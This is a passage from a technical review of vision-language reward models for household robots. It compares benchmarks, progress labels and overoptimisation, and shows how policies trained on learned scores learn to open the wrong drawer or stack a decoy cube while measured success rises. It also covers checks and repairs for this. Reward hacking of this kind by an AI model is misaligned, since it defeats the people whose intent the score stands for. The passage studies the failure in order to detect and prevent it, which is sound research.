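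It is less clear how much the artificial failures help with real ones. Leaving them out of training raised the smaller RoboReward model's error from 0.85 to 1.45, but much of the test set consists of artificial failures made in the same way. On the 1,000 test examples from real policy attempts that people had scored, the error was 0.81 with them and 0.80 without. The model seems to have learned from them to check videos against instructions, which is valuable, but not to score real attempts more accurately.

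For the robot experiments, the researchers trained a policy on two new tasks with three rewards. The human reward was 1 if a person judged the attempt a success and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

These figures also come from 20 trials each, so human rewards led to two more successes than RoboReward on the drawer task and five more on the monkey task. On short tasks with an obvious outcome, the model can replace much of the human effort, though probably not all.

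### Rankings that depend on the test

A third method, TOPReward, needs no reward training at all. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, give an ordinary vision-language model the video so far and a statement that the robot in it completes the task. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer "True":

r_t = log P("True", given the video up to t and the instruction)

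If this probability rises from 1% to 10% to 60% as a mug approaches the sink, the reward rises from −4.6 to −2.3 to −0.5. Prompting openly available models to write a percentage works much worse. Chen and colleagues think this is because the models are bad at producing numbers, even when they represent the video well.

TOPReward does badly in the Robometer paper's tests but beats Robometer in its own paper's tests. Both papers ran TOPReward on a model of the same size. Higher values are better in every row.

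| Test | RoboReward | Robometer | TOPReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's: correlation with time | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Robometer's: ranking of attempts (τ) | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| TOPReward's: order of frames | – | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| TOPReward's: telling successes from failures | – | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| TOPReward's: matching videos to 20 instructions | – | 0.15 | 0.42 |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the measures. Robometer's correlation favours a score that rises in a straight line, while TOPReward's test of frame order checks only that it rises. Adding the usual chat formatting to the question can also make TOPReward substantially worse.

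Tests on real robots also give TOPReward some support. The researchers fine-tuned a policy on 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks, giving more weight to moments when the reward rose. The policy completed 68% of the subtasks, compared with 48% when every moment counted equally.

The newest paper, *Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), reports that its larger model outperforms earlier specialised reward models by over 10 percentage points on a benchmark with a balanced mix of successes and failures. The larger model also beats OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on that benchmark, and a smaller version beats Robometer. Both versions were trained on only 16,321 trajectories. Robometer and RoboReward therefore no longer hold the best published results, but it is hard to say which model would suit a household best, because each of these four papers ranks its own model first on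 a benchmark that it introduced.

### Labels about completion

Software derived Robometer's "preferences" from instructions, records of success and rewound videos. Nobody was asked which attempt they liked better, so these are not preferences in the sense used so far. Liang and colleagues describe human scores for 12,379 attempts, about 1.2% of the data, and for some of the examples they took from RoboReward. Those scores measure partial success, so they too are mainly about completion.

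A robot that slams plates into the sink can still score highly if nothing breaks, because a rough demonstration and a gentle one of the same length both count as successes and have the same progress labels. The artificial failures show the wrong task, an unfinished task or a task being undone, but never a task finished badly. RoboReward's scale describes only the final state, so both attempts would get a 5. Speed is a partial exception, since a policy that finishes sooner can collect the high scores sooner.

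Real failures contain some information about care. In one example from Liang and colleagues, Robometer's score rises as a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops sharply when the marker falls. But they acknowledge that the model can't directly measure contact forces or grip stability, and may miss problems with either until they become visible. They suggest adding a separate safety output trained on safety labels. A household could also add "quietly" to the instruction, but the models receive no sound.

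A general-purpose model therefore seems most useful for providing one of several scores. It could score whether the table is clear, so people would only need to judge how the robot cleared it.

### Progress that stalls or goes backwards

Time elapsed over total time is a flawed measure even of completion, because it rises at a constant rate however much the robot gets done. If a robot spends 30 of 40 seconds lining up a pan with a slot in the dishwasher, the label is 0.75 before the pan has gone in. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey of progress rewards that waiting, searching and careful alignment produce long plateaus, and that a model must also distinguish slow progress from none.

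One remedy is to label the stages of a task. SARM, a stage-aware reward model, learns from demonstrations labelled this way, so that finishing a stage counts as the same amount of progress however long it took. Each procedure needs its own labels, so somebody has to divide folding a towel and loading a dishwasher into stages separately.

SARM learned to recognise setbacks from reversed video, much as Robometer does. But a reversed video of a robot putting a glass on a shelf shows the robot taking it down, not dropping it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore collected videos of real mistakes for *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. Their dataset has 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels or medicine bottles, with every stage marked. In 263 of them the robot makes a mistake, such as dropping an object, and then recovers.

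Without mistakes, the progress label rises steadily from the start of a stage to its end. During a mistake that lasts L frames, it falls instead, by this amount per frame:

fall = min(previous rise per frame, v / L)

where v is the progress just before the mistake. The second term keeps the label from going below 0. Suppose progress has reached 60% and was rising by 1 percentage point per second when the robot drops a bottle and spends five seconds on the mistake. The label falls to 55%. If the stage should end at 75% and the robot needs ten more seconds, the label then rises by 2 points per second.

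This rule measures a mistake by how long it lasts. In the same situation, a glass that shatters in half a second would lower the score by half a point, while ten seconds of fumbling with a napkin would lower it by ten. Every recording also ends in success, so the dataset contains no damage that prevents the robot from finishing. It covers setbacks like a dropped spoon better than the accidents a household would mind most.

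Wang and colleagues trained SARM and their own model, REMORA, on these labels. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contain mistakes, REMORA's average error was 3.3 percentage points and SARM's was 3.5. SARM ordered the moments of a recording slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.98 against 0.96, but its score was much jumpier from frame to frame. Mistakes make up only about 3% of the marked stages by length in the bottle recordings, so neither average error shows how well the models handle mistakes.

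Yuheng measures progress against reference images instead of elapsed time. A user supplies several frames from one successful demonstration and assigns a progress value to each, and the model places every new frame on that scale. A household could decide that getting the pan into its slot is worth 60% of the task. AI models produced the training labels by judging each attempt, including those that stalled or failed, against a written description of the task's stages. Training on these labels halved the error per frame compared with training the same network on time elapsed over total time, which is fairly direct evidence that the usual label does harm. One demonstration per chore is also much less work for the household than hundreds of comparisons.

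### Repeated steps and finished work out of sight

Clearing a table involves repeating the same movement many times, so picking up the third plate may look almost identical to picking up the seventh. Once the dishwasher door closes, no camera shows how many plates are inside. The correct progress score therefore depends on what happened earlier.

Robometer uses eight frames per video, including the first and the current one. Ten minutes into a chore, evenly spaced frames would be about 86 seconds apart, so the robot could put away several plates between frames. Liang and colleagues accept that this limits the model on very long tasks and on tasks where the camera misses part of the scene. Yuheng has even less memory because it evaluates each new frame without the earlier frames of the attempt.

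REMORA keeps a running memory for each camera and updates it with every new frame. On the parcel task, its average error was 1.10 percentage points. Versions given four frames instead of a running memory had an error of 1.49 when the frames covered a tenth of a second, 1.20 when they covered one second and 1.14 when they covered three. Memory helped, but most of the benefit came from the last three seconds. The task has at most four stages and does not require counting, so this experiment doesn't show that the model could keep track of twelve plates.

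Look-alike steps cause another problem when a model averages its predictions. If a frame could equally well come from 30% or 70% of the way through a task, the average is 50%, which is wrong in either case. REMORA predicts a probability for each level of progress, finds the peaks, and picks the one nearest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, this rule gave an error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for taking the median of the same predictions. On the parcel task, where only one of the 196 test recordings contains a mistake, the median was slightly better. The rule could also prolong an error, since a wrong estimate makes the wrong peak the nearest one next time.

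Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStep*, replace the overall progress score with a counter. A vision-language model first splits the task into steps, such as grasping a mug, moving it over the sink and letting go, and writes reward code for each step. While the robot works, a second vision-language model checks camera images to determine whether the current step is complete. If it is, the counter moves on. The reward at each moment is

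reward = reward for the current step + bonus if the step was just completed + safety terms

The policy also receives the counter as an input, so it can distinguish the third plate from the seventh. Once the check accepts a step, it stays counted even if a door then closes. In simulation, policies trained this way could move up to ten objects in a row, at three steps per object, with a modest drop in success at the end. A version without steps learned to move one object but failed on the longer sequences.

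The experiment also covered 75 simulated tasks on which policies learned from scratch.

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Robometer | 4.4% |
| TOPReward | 4.5% |
| RoboReward | 8.1% |
| A bonus for each completed step and nothing else | 11.8% |
| RoboStep, with a vision-language model checking the steps | 49.0% |
| RoboStep, with rules checking the steps | 58.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are better at verifying steps than at predicting overall progress. But the comparison is uneven, because RoboStep's code for each step uses exact positions from the simulator, while Robometer, TOPReward and RoboReward work from images. With only the bonuses, success was 11.8%, so much of the advantage probably comes from the guidance within each step. The other models also scored low partly because the test was harder than their own robot experiments, in which the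 policies could already do the task occasionally or learned from demonstrations.

The rules that check steps also rely on the simulator, and they beat the vision-language model overall. But the vision-language model led to higher success rates on tasks with cloth and other soft objects (32%, against 27% for the rules) and on tasks with liquids (52%, against 40%). This result is encouraging for chores because it is hard to write a rule for when a towel is properly folded.

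Exact positions are not available in a home, so the researchers rebuilt four real scenes in a simulator, trained policies there and ran them on a real robot. The policies succeeded 25% of the time on average, compared with 17% for policies without the counter. The tasks were simple, such as closing a laptop or putting a pen in a cup, and none involved cloth or liquid.

The counter also has to move back when something undoes a completed step. In a test on four simulated tasks, the researchers disturbed the scene and let the vision-language model correct the counter by comparing a reference image with the current one. The policies, which had no training in recovery, then succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 1.5% when the counter could only move forward. This correction works only if the damage is visible. If a stack of plates topples inside a closed cupboard, the images don't change, so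 the model has no basis for moving the counter back.

### The cost of checking often

A robot may choose a new movement many times a second, but a large vision-language model has to process several frames and an instruction for each score. The survey by Zhang and colleagues identifies the resulting delay as an obstacle to using such models while a robot works. TOPReward doesn't write out an answer, but it still processes the whole video so far for each new score. RoboReward avoids most of this computation by scoring each attempt only once, which leaves the robot without feedback during the attempt.

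The delay does not rule out training on a real robot. Robometer's single-stage experiment completed 10,000 steps in at most 45 minutes, or nearly four per second. For longer chores, the survey recommends a small, fast model for frequent updates and a large one for important transitions or uncertain moments. RoboStep already does something similar, using quick code within each step and a vision-language model at the boundaries between steps.

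Checking less often can improve the success rate. On one set of simulated tasks, policies succeeded 13% of the time when RoboStep checked every 16 movements, 24% when it checked every 64, and 31% when it checked every 128. On a second set, the middle of three intervals was best, and on a third set, the interval made little difference.

Frequent checks probably do harm because each one is another chance to accept an unfinished step. In a separate test with artificial errors, wrongly accepting 30% of unfinished steps cut success from 94% to 22%, while wrongly rejecting 30% of finished steps cut it only to 66%. After a wrong rejection, the robot loses some time until the next check, but after a wrong acceptance it moves on to the next plate while the last one is still on the table.

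## What happens when a robot is trained on the score

Developers usually test a reward model on recorded attempts before a robot trains on it. Such a test takes far fewer resources than training a policy, but it helps only if the models that do best on recordings also produce the best policies. The evidence on whether they do looks contradictory at first.

### Does an accurate reward model give a good policy?

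Lee and colleagues, who built RoboReward, found that more accurate reward models generally produced better policies. They compared copies of a reward model saved at different stages of training, along with the general-purpose model it started from, by measuring each one's average error on recordings it had not seen. They then used each model to train policies for three simulated robot-arm tasks. The correlation between the models' accuracy and the policies' performance was 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

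Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have a low error on its training data and still produce a policy with high regret, meaning one that earns much less true reward than the best policy would.

The correlation and the proof can both be right, because the correlation describes one experiment and the proof shows that it isn't guaranteed. Suppose that in one recorded attempt in a thousand, the robot hides the dirty plates in a cupboard, and a reward model gives these attempts a score of 1 when they deserve 0. If its other scores are all correct, its average error is only 0.001. But hiding plates is easier than washing them, so a policy trained on these scores may learn to do it every time, which would raise the average error on its attempts to 1.

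*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical paper on language models, gives an upper bound on the damage that depends on the reward model's error on its training data and on how far the policy's behaviour departs from that data. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, this departure was probably small, because the policies had already learned the tasks from demonstrations and the training method adjusted only the random noise fed into them. The copies also differed mainly in how long they had trained, so a copy with fewer errors overall probably had fewer errors of every kind.

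Accuracy is a weaker predictor of training results when the reward models differ in other ways. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models on each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the ground truth. They compared how often each reward model ranked answers correctly with how much training on it helped. The correlation was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. They argue that this is because some errors do little harm. If a bad answer's score is too high but still below the average for the language model's answers, training generally makes that answer rarer. Ignoring such errors usually made accuracy a better predictor, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

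Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made the best direct comparison for robots in *Large Reward Models*. They took a policy that had learned simulated tasks from demonstrations and trained it further on several rewards.

| Reward used for further training | Success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward | 53.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Wu and colleagues' progress model | 58.9% |
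| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

RoboReward ranked first on its own benchmark, but the policy trained on its scores here ended slightly worse than it began. The comparison puts RoboReward at a disadvantage because it was trained to score finished attempts, while in this training it had to give a score every ten steps. Each figure also comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

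The results on real robots were less ambiguous. Wu and colleagues scored 60 recorded attempts at each of four tasks and retrained the policy to imitate the best ones. When an ordinary vision-language model scored the attempts, success at opening a drawer fell from 46.7% to 18.3%. When they first specialised the same model for judging robot progress, success rose to 61.7%. Yet when the task was pulling a tissue from its box, the ordinary model helped more than the specialised one, raising success from 8% to 95%. A good result on one chore is therefore weak evidence that a scorer is safe to use on another.

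### When the score rises and the behaviour gets worse

Overoptimisation means training a policy so hard on an imperfect score that the true result gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it in language models. A large reward model judged pairs of answers in place of people, smaller reward models were trained on its judgements, and policies were trained to score well on the smaller models. The large model's score for these policies rose and then fell, roughly as d(α − β log d). α and β are fitted constants, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far a policy's behaviour has moved from where it started. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model.

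*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a robot policy was trained on a nut-assembly task using only a vision-language model's reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task because the model kept signalling success too early.

Anyone who measured true success would notice both of these problems. *CriticHack* describes a harm that grows while true success is also rising.

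### Opening the wrong drawer

In the first of its two tasks, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The simulator's record of the drawers' positions puts every attempt into one of three classes, without using the reward model:

- Success: the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open.
- Wrong-object failure: the middle drawer does not, and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.
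- Other failure: everything else.

In the second task, the arm must place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, sits nearby, and stacking the decoy counts as a wrong-object failure.

The drawer policy first learned from demonstrations. Each training run then gave it 5,040 practice attempts with one of four rewards. The first was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight frames. The second was RoboReward's score. The third was the procedure that Robometer's developers recommend, which also uses its progress score and stops counting once the model detects success. The fourth was a ground-truth reward, the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Every trained policy was tested on the same 512 attempts. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of them and made a wrong-object failure in 14.1%.

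| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Robometer's recommended procedure | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| Ground truth | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The 1.6-point change is within the margin of error. Wrong-object failures increased in all five Robometer runs behind these figures and in three later ones. Only the reward differed between the compared runs, so the learned rewards caused the increase. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement.

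These figures exclude attempts in which the robot opened both drawers, because those count as successes. If they are included, the increase in attempts that opened the upper drawer was 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 points with the ground-truth reward.

The researchers then ran the policies on a real robot arm and a matching cabinet, with 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the ground truth. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer, which could be due to chance, and after training the robot opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. Opening the wrong drawer does no damage, but a robot with the same fault might throw away the wrong box of leftovers.

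### How a good average hid the problem

Before training, Robometer separated the starting policy's successes from its failures well overall, but barely separated successes from wrong-object failures. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.850 across all attempts and 0.539 when the only failures included were wrong-object ones. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

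The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common each is. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures (17%) and 352 were others (83%). Robometer's AUROC between successes and the others was 0.914, so

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

In most failures the robot achieved very little, and Robometer detected these easily. A model that scored every wrong-object failure above every success would still get 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.76 overall.

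To find out what Robometer had missed, the researchers rescored recorded attempts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell to about 0.01, so the model could distinguish between kinds of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for attempts that had opened the top one. RoboReward made the same mistake. Both models had been trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction, but apparently this did not teach them to match the drawer to the instruction. *CriticHack* recommends training reward models on failures in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

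### Which outcomes become more common

Robometer did score successes slightly higher than wrong-object failures, 0.64 against 0.61 on average. To see why both became more common, consider a training method that maximises the average score minus a penalty for straying from the starting policy:

average of r(τ) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here r(τ) is the score of trajectory τ, and β sets the size of the penalty. The new policy produces τ with probability π(τ), and the starting policy produces it with probability π₀(τ). KL(π, π₀) is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the new policy's trajectories.

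The best policy under this rule multiplies each trajectory's starting probability by an exponential of its score:

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes two steps:

1. Rearranging the formula gives r(τ) = β log(π*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z.
2. Putting this into the rule above turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

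This is the exponential tilt. The strength of the training is k = 1/β. If one trajectory scores 1 point higher than another, training multiplies its frequency relative to the other by e^k.

On the drawer task, successes started at 17.2% with an average score of 0.64, wrong-object failures at 14.1% with 0.61, and other failures at 68.7% with about 0.18. Suppose every attempt in a class gets exactly its class's average. At strength 2, the three classes have these weights:

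- Success: 0.172 × exp(2 × 0.64) = 0.62
- Wrong-object failure: 0.141 × exp(2 × 0.61) = 0.48
- Other failure: 0.687 × exp(2 × 0.18) = 0.98

The weights add up to 2.08. Dividing by this total gives 30% successes, 23% wrong-object failures and 47% other failures. The table shows the same calculation at other strengths.

| Strength | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
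| 0 (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 5 | 47% | 34% | 19% |
| 9 | 59% | 37% | 4% |
| 20 | 69% | 31% | 0% |

As the strength increases, an outcome becomes more common while its score is above the policy's current average. In this example, the average starts at 0.32, well below the scores of both successes and wrong-object failures, so at first both become more common and the other failures become less common. Wrong-object failures begin to decline only at a strength of about 9, when the average passes their score of 0.61, and they decline slowly because successes score only 0.03 higher.

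Real scores vary within each class, and under strong training the highest scores matter most. *CriticHack* includes a simpler form of training in which the policy only chooses among 24 fixed noise inputs, so it can concentrate on the few that score best. In two such runs on the drawer task with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts in one run and from 14 to 53 in the other, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. This is ordinary overoptimisation, and the same formula predicts it.

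The formula is only approximate for full training. The researchers reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts until their average score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. Over all eight Robometer runs, they actually rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points. Reweighting can't account for behaviour that the starting policy never showed, which may be why it underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures.

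The tilt also suggests a better way to measure a reward model's accuracy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes weighting errors exponentially, so that they count most where the trained policy will operate most often.

### When one objective is easier than another

The tilt describes the best policy for a given penalty, but training may stall before it gets there. This matters for rewards that add up several objectives. Shang and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each outcome is unrelated to the others. Training then pushes up an outcome's weight in the policy at a rate of

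probability × (score − average score)

so a common outcome with a middling score can grow faster than a rare one with a high score.

Suppose a reward gives half a point each for clearing the table quickly and for doing it carefully. The starting policy is quick but rough in 30% of attempts, quick and careful in 1%, and neither in the rest, so its average score is 0.16. The push towards each kind of attempt is its frequency multiplied by how far its score exceeds that average. This is 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 for quick, rough attempts and 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for quick, careful ones, which is about 12 times weaker. The policy may become almost entirely quick and rough before it learns anything about care, and by then it produces so few careful attempts that it learns from them very slowly.

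Shang and colleagues saw this in a small language model that had to satisfy two constraints on its writing. When the model earned half a point for each constraint, it sometimes learned only the easier one. Rewarding it only for meeting both could teach it both. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, either reward tended to work.

A beginner robot would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward for a long chore. It therefore seems safer to start with careful demonstrations, so that the robot makes careful attempts often enough for training to favour them.

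### A check before training

Since the tilt needs only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, developers can use it to look for trouble in advance. *CriticHack* proposes four steps:

1. Run the starting policy, for between 120 and 512 attempts in these experiments.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
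4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect them to become more common.

In the drawer experiments, training can turn any kind of attempt into a wrong-object failure, so the check compares those failures with the average of all attempts. In stacking, the starting policy picks a cube largely by its position, and training mainly shifts it from one position to the other, so the check compares stacks of the decoy with stacks of the target. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube from one of the two positions, whether that cube was the target or the decoy. The researchers tested the check with the target in each position and with a mixture of near-red and blue decoys.

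| Task | Reward | Score of wrong-object failures | Score of competing attempts | Prediction | Wrong-object failures before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Growth | 14%, 25% |
| Drawer | RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | Growth | 14%, 26% |
| Drawer | Robometer's recommended procedure | 0.70 | 0.63 | Growth | 14%, 25% |
| Drawer, different layout and starting policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Growth | 17%, 20% |
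| Drawer | Robometer with the repair described below | 0.19 | 0.27 | No growth | 14%, 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in the favoured position | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Growth | 20%, 69% |
| Stacking, target in the favoured position | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No growth | 18%, 0% |
| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy in the favoured position | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No growth | 18%, 0% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in the favoured position | Robometer with the repair | 0.01 | 0.55 | No growth | 20%, 0% |

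All nine predictions were correct, and the researchers made seven of them before training. The learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than a ground-truth reward did where the check predicted growth, and no more elsewhere. The stacking results are especially convincing because just swapping two cubes reversed both the prediction and the outcome.

The check depends on choosing the right attempts for comparison. With the target in the favoured position, stacks of the decoy scored 0.52 and the average over all attempts was 0.34, so the version of the check used for drawers would have wrongly predicted that stacking the decoy would become more common. Choosing the right attempts requires knowing how the starting policy makes its choices, which will be harder in a kitchen with fifty objects than on a table with two cubes. The check also covers only failures that someone has thought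 to label and that the starting policy already makes sometimes.

The check doesn't need a simulator, though, because a person can label the attempts from video. On videos of the real robot's 120 trials before training, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 over all trials, so the check would have given the right warning there too. Labelling 120 short videos takes an evening. A household could use the same videos to check whether rough attempts score above the average, which seems likely if the reward measures only completion.

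### Putting the other objects back

When the check predicts a problem, the reward has to change. One option is to score each attempt twice, once with the real instruction and once with an instruction that names the wrong drawer, and subtract the second score from the first. This made the ranking worse, because Robometer barely distinguishes the drawers and the difference ranked most wrong-object failures above successes.

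*CriticHack* proposes a repair that changes the images instead. After each simulated attempt, a program goes back to the eight moments used for Robometer's images. At each one, it returns every object that the instruction does not name to its original position, leaves the robot and the named objects where they were, and renders a new image for Robometer to score. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show the drawer as it was at the start, so the attempt earns nothing for opening it.

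In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong-object failures to 69%, training on the repaired reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, about the same as with the ground-truth reward. On the real robot, policies trained in simulation on the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on plain Robometer. Success rates were similar for both.

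Two further experiments show that the key step is returning the objects. Rendering the images again without moving anything did not fix the problem. Withholding reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre cut the drawer policy's successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because nearly all successful attempts nudge another drawer slightly.

The repair requires the exact position of every object and a way to render the scene with some of them moved, and a robot practising in a real home has neither. Its developers could train it in a simulated copy of the kitchen, but the robot could not use the repair to keep learning from its daily work. Editing the camera images might work instead, but *CriticHack* does not test this.

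Household instructions also name few of the objects involved. "Clear the table", for example, doesn't name the plates. To fetch a saucepan from under a frying pan, a robot has to move the frying pan, and editing the images to put it back would produce an impossible scene. The repair also removes evidence of damage, since a vase that the robot knocked over would be upright again. The reward then doesn't depend on what happens to other objects, though a household wants the robot to take care of them.

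### Penalties, ensembles and fresh feedback

Other remedies do not require a simulator. The most common is the penalty in the tilt for straying from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve the true score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point, though they warn that this may depend on the settings.

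*CriticHack* found something similar on the second drawer layout. A quarter of the way through training, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7. By the end, success had risen by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. A tighter limit would have prevented some of the added failures, but also much of the gain in success.

A penalty makes more sense against errors in parts of the reward that few comparisons cover, and the right size then depends on how much data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve:

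gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given request. If K is much smaller than the logarithm, the policy wastes some of the data. If K is much larger, the extra divergence can't raise the limit and the policy risks overoptimising. In tests with language models, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

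Because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, adding more comparisons raises it only slowly. With p equal to 1, the limit is 3.9σ for a thousand comparisons and 4.9σ for a hundred thousand, an increase of about a quarter for a hundred times as many comparisons. Choosing comparisons better may help a household more than collecting more of them.

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately for the same job. The policy receives the lowest score in the group, or the average score reduced according to how much the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that this always reduced overoptimisation when language models were trained by reinforcement learning. Combined with a small penalty for straying from the original model, it prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance.

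Ensembles work when the models make different mistakes. Different groups built Robometer and RoboReward using different training methods, yet both models gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer, so taking the lower of their two scores would probably not have helped much.

Fresh feedback can correct mistakes that the models share, because people judge what the policy has begun to do. In one *CriticHack* experiment, a small classifier learned to recognise success from 384 labelled attempts at the drawer task, most by policies from earlier rounds of training. Training the policy with this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, and multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave no further improvement. The labels came from the simulator, but a person could have provided them by watching the videos. However, the classifier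 works for only one task, and a general-purpose reward model is meant to make such labelling unnecessary.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied how best to organise repeated feedback for language models. Each of the four rounds had new comparisons, a new reward model and more policy training. A larger reward model again made the comparisons in place of people. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Averaging the reward models from different rounds added little, although the larger of the two sizes tested benefited more.

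The starting point for each round also mattered. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimised, partly because they had stopped trying varied behaviour. Returning to the original policy each time was the most reliable approach. Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on a robot doing chores, where it would take much more time and labour. A language model can produce a thousand new answers in minutes, but a robot would have to practise the chore again from the beginning, with real objects and someone watching.

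## Side effects and preferences that nobody states

Fresh feedback can correct a score only where the attempts that people compare differ. Suppose a household compares 500 pairs of clips of a robot clearing the table, and the vase on the sideboard stays intact in all of them. If the reward is a weighted sum of tidiness and intact vases, the difference between two clips is

R_A − R_B = w_tidy × (tidiness_A − tidiness_B) + w_vase × (1 − 1)

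The last term is 0 for any value of w_vase, so weights of 100, 0 and −100 predict the same choices and produce the same loss. Another 50,000 pairs like these would not help determine the weight.

A reward model's mistake is easier to correct when it concerns something visible in the clips, even if the mistake does a lot of harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a score that is right except that it gives a small reward for an intermediate step. In a household version, putting a plate in the dishwasher earns 100 and fetching the next plate takes 1,000 steps, but the score wrongly gives 5 for every step spent holding a plate over the rack. Loading plates earns about 0.1 per step and standing still with a plate earns 5, so the best policy under this score is never to let go of the plate. Anyone who sees a clip of this will mark it down, and training can then remove the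 wrong reward. When the score omits an objective, the clips usually show nothing wrong until the robot breaks the vase.

In *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (2019), Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that people easily forget to state their preferences for things to stay the same, because there are so many of them and the home normally satisfies them. They imagine a robot waiter that earns 1 point for each dish it serves and is rewarded more for serving sooner. It might track dirt onto the furniture, knock over the wine bottles in its hurry, or split one dish into several to earn more points.

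### How much an omitted objective can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked how bad the outcome can get when a robot's score omits something a person wants. In their model, the world has L attributes and the person wants more of each one, but the score depends on only some of them. Because time, space and effort are limited, beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot keeps raising its score as far as these limits allow.

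The paper's example is a content recommendation system with four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. The same limit can apply to a robot at a dinner table, with tidiness, speed, quiet and care as the four attributes. Suppose the household values the sum of all four, but the robot's score counts only tidiness and speed.

| Stage | Tidiness | Speed | Quiet | Care | Robot's score | Household's total |
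|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early training | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
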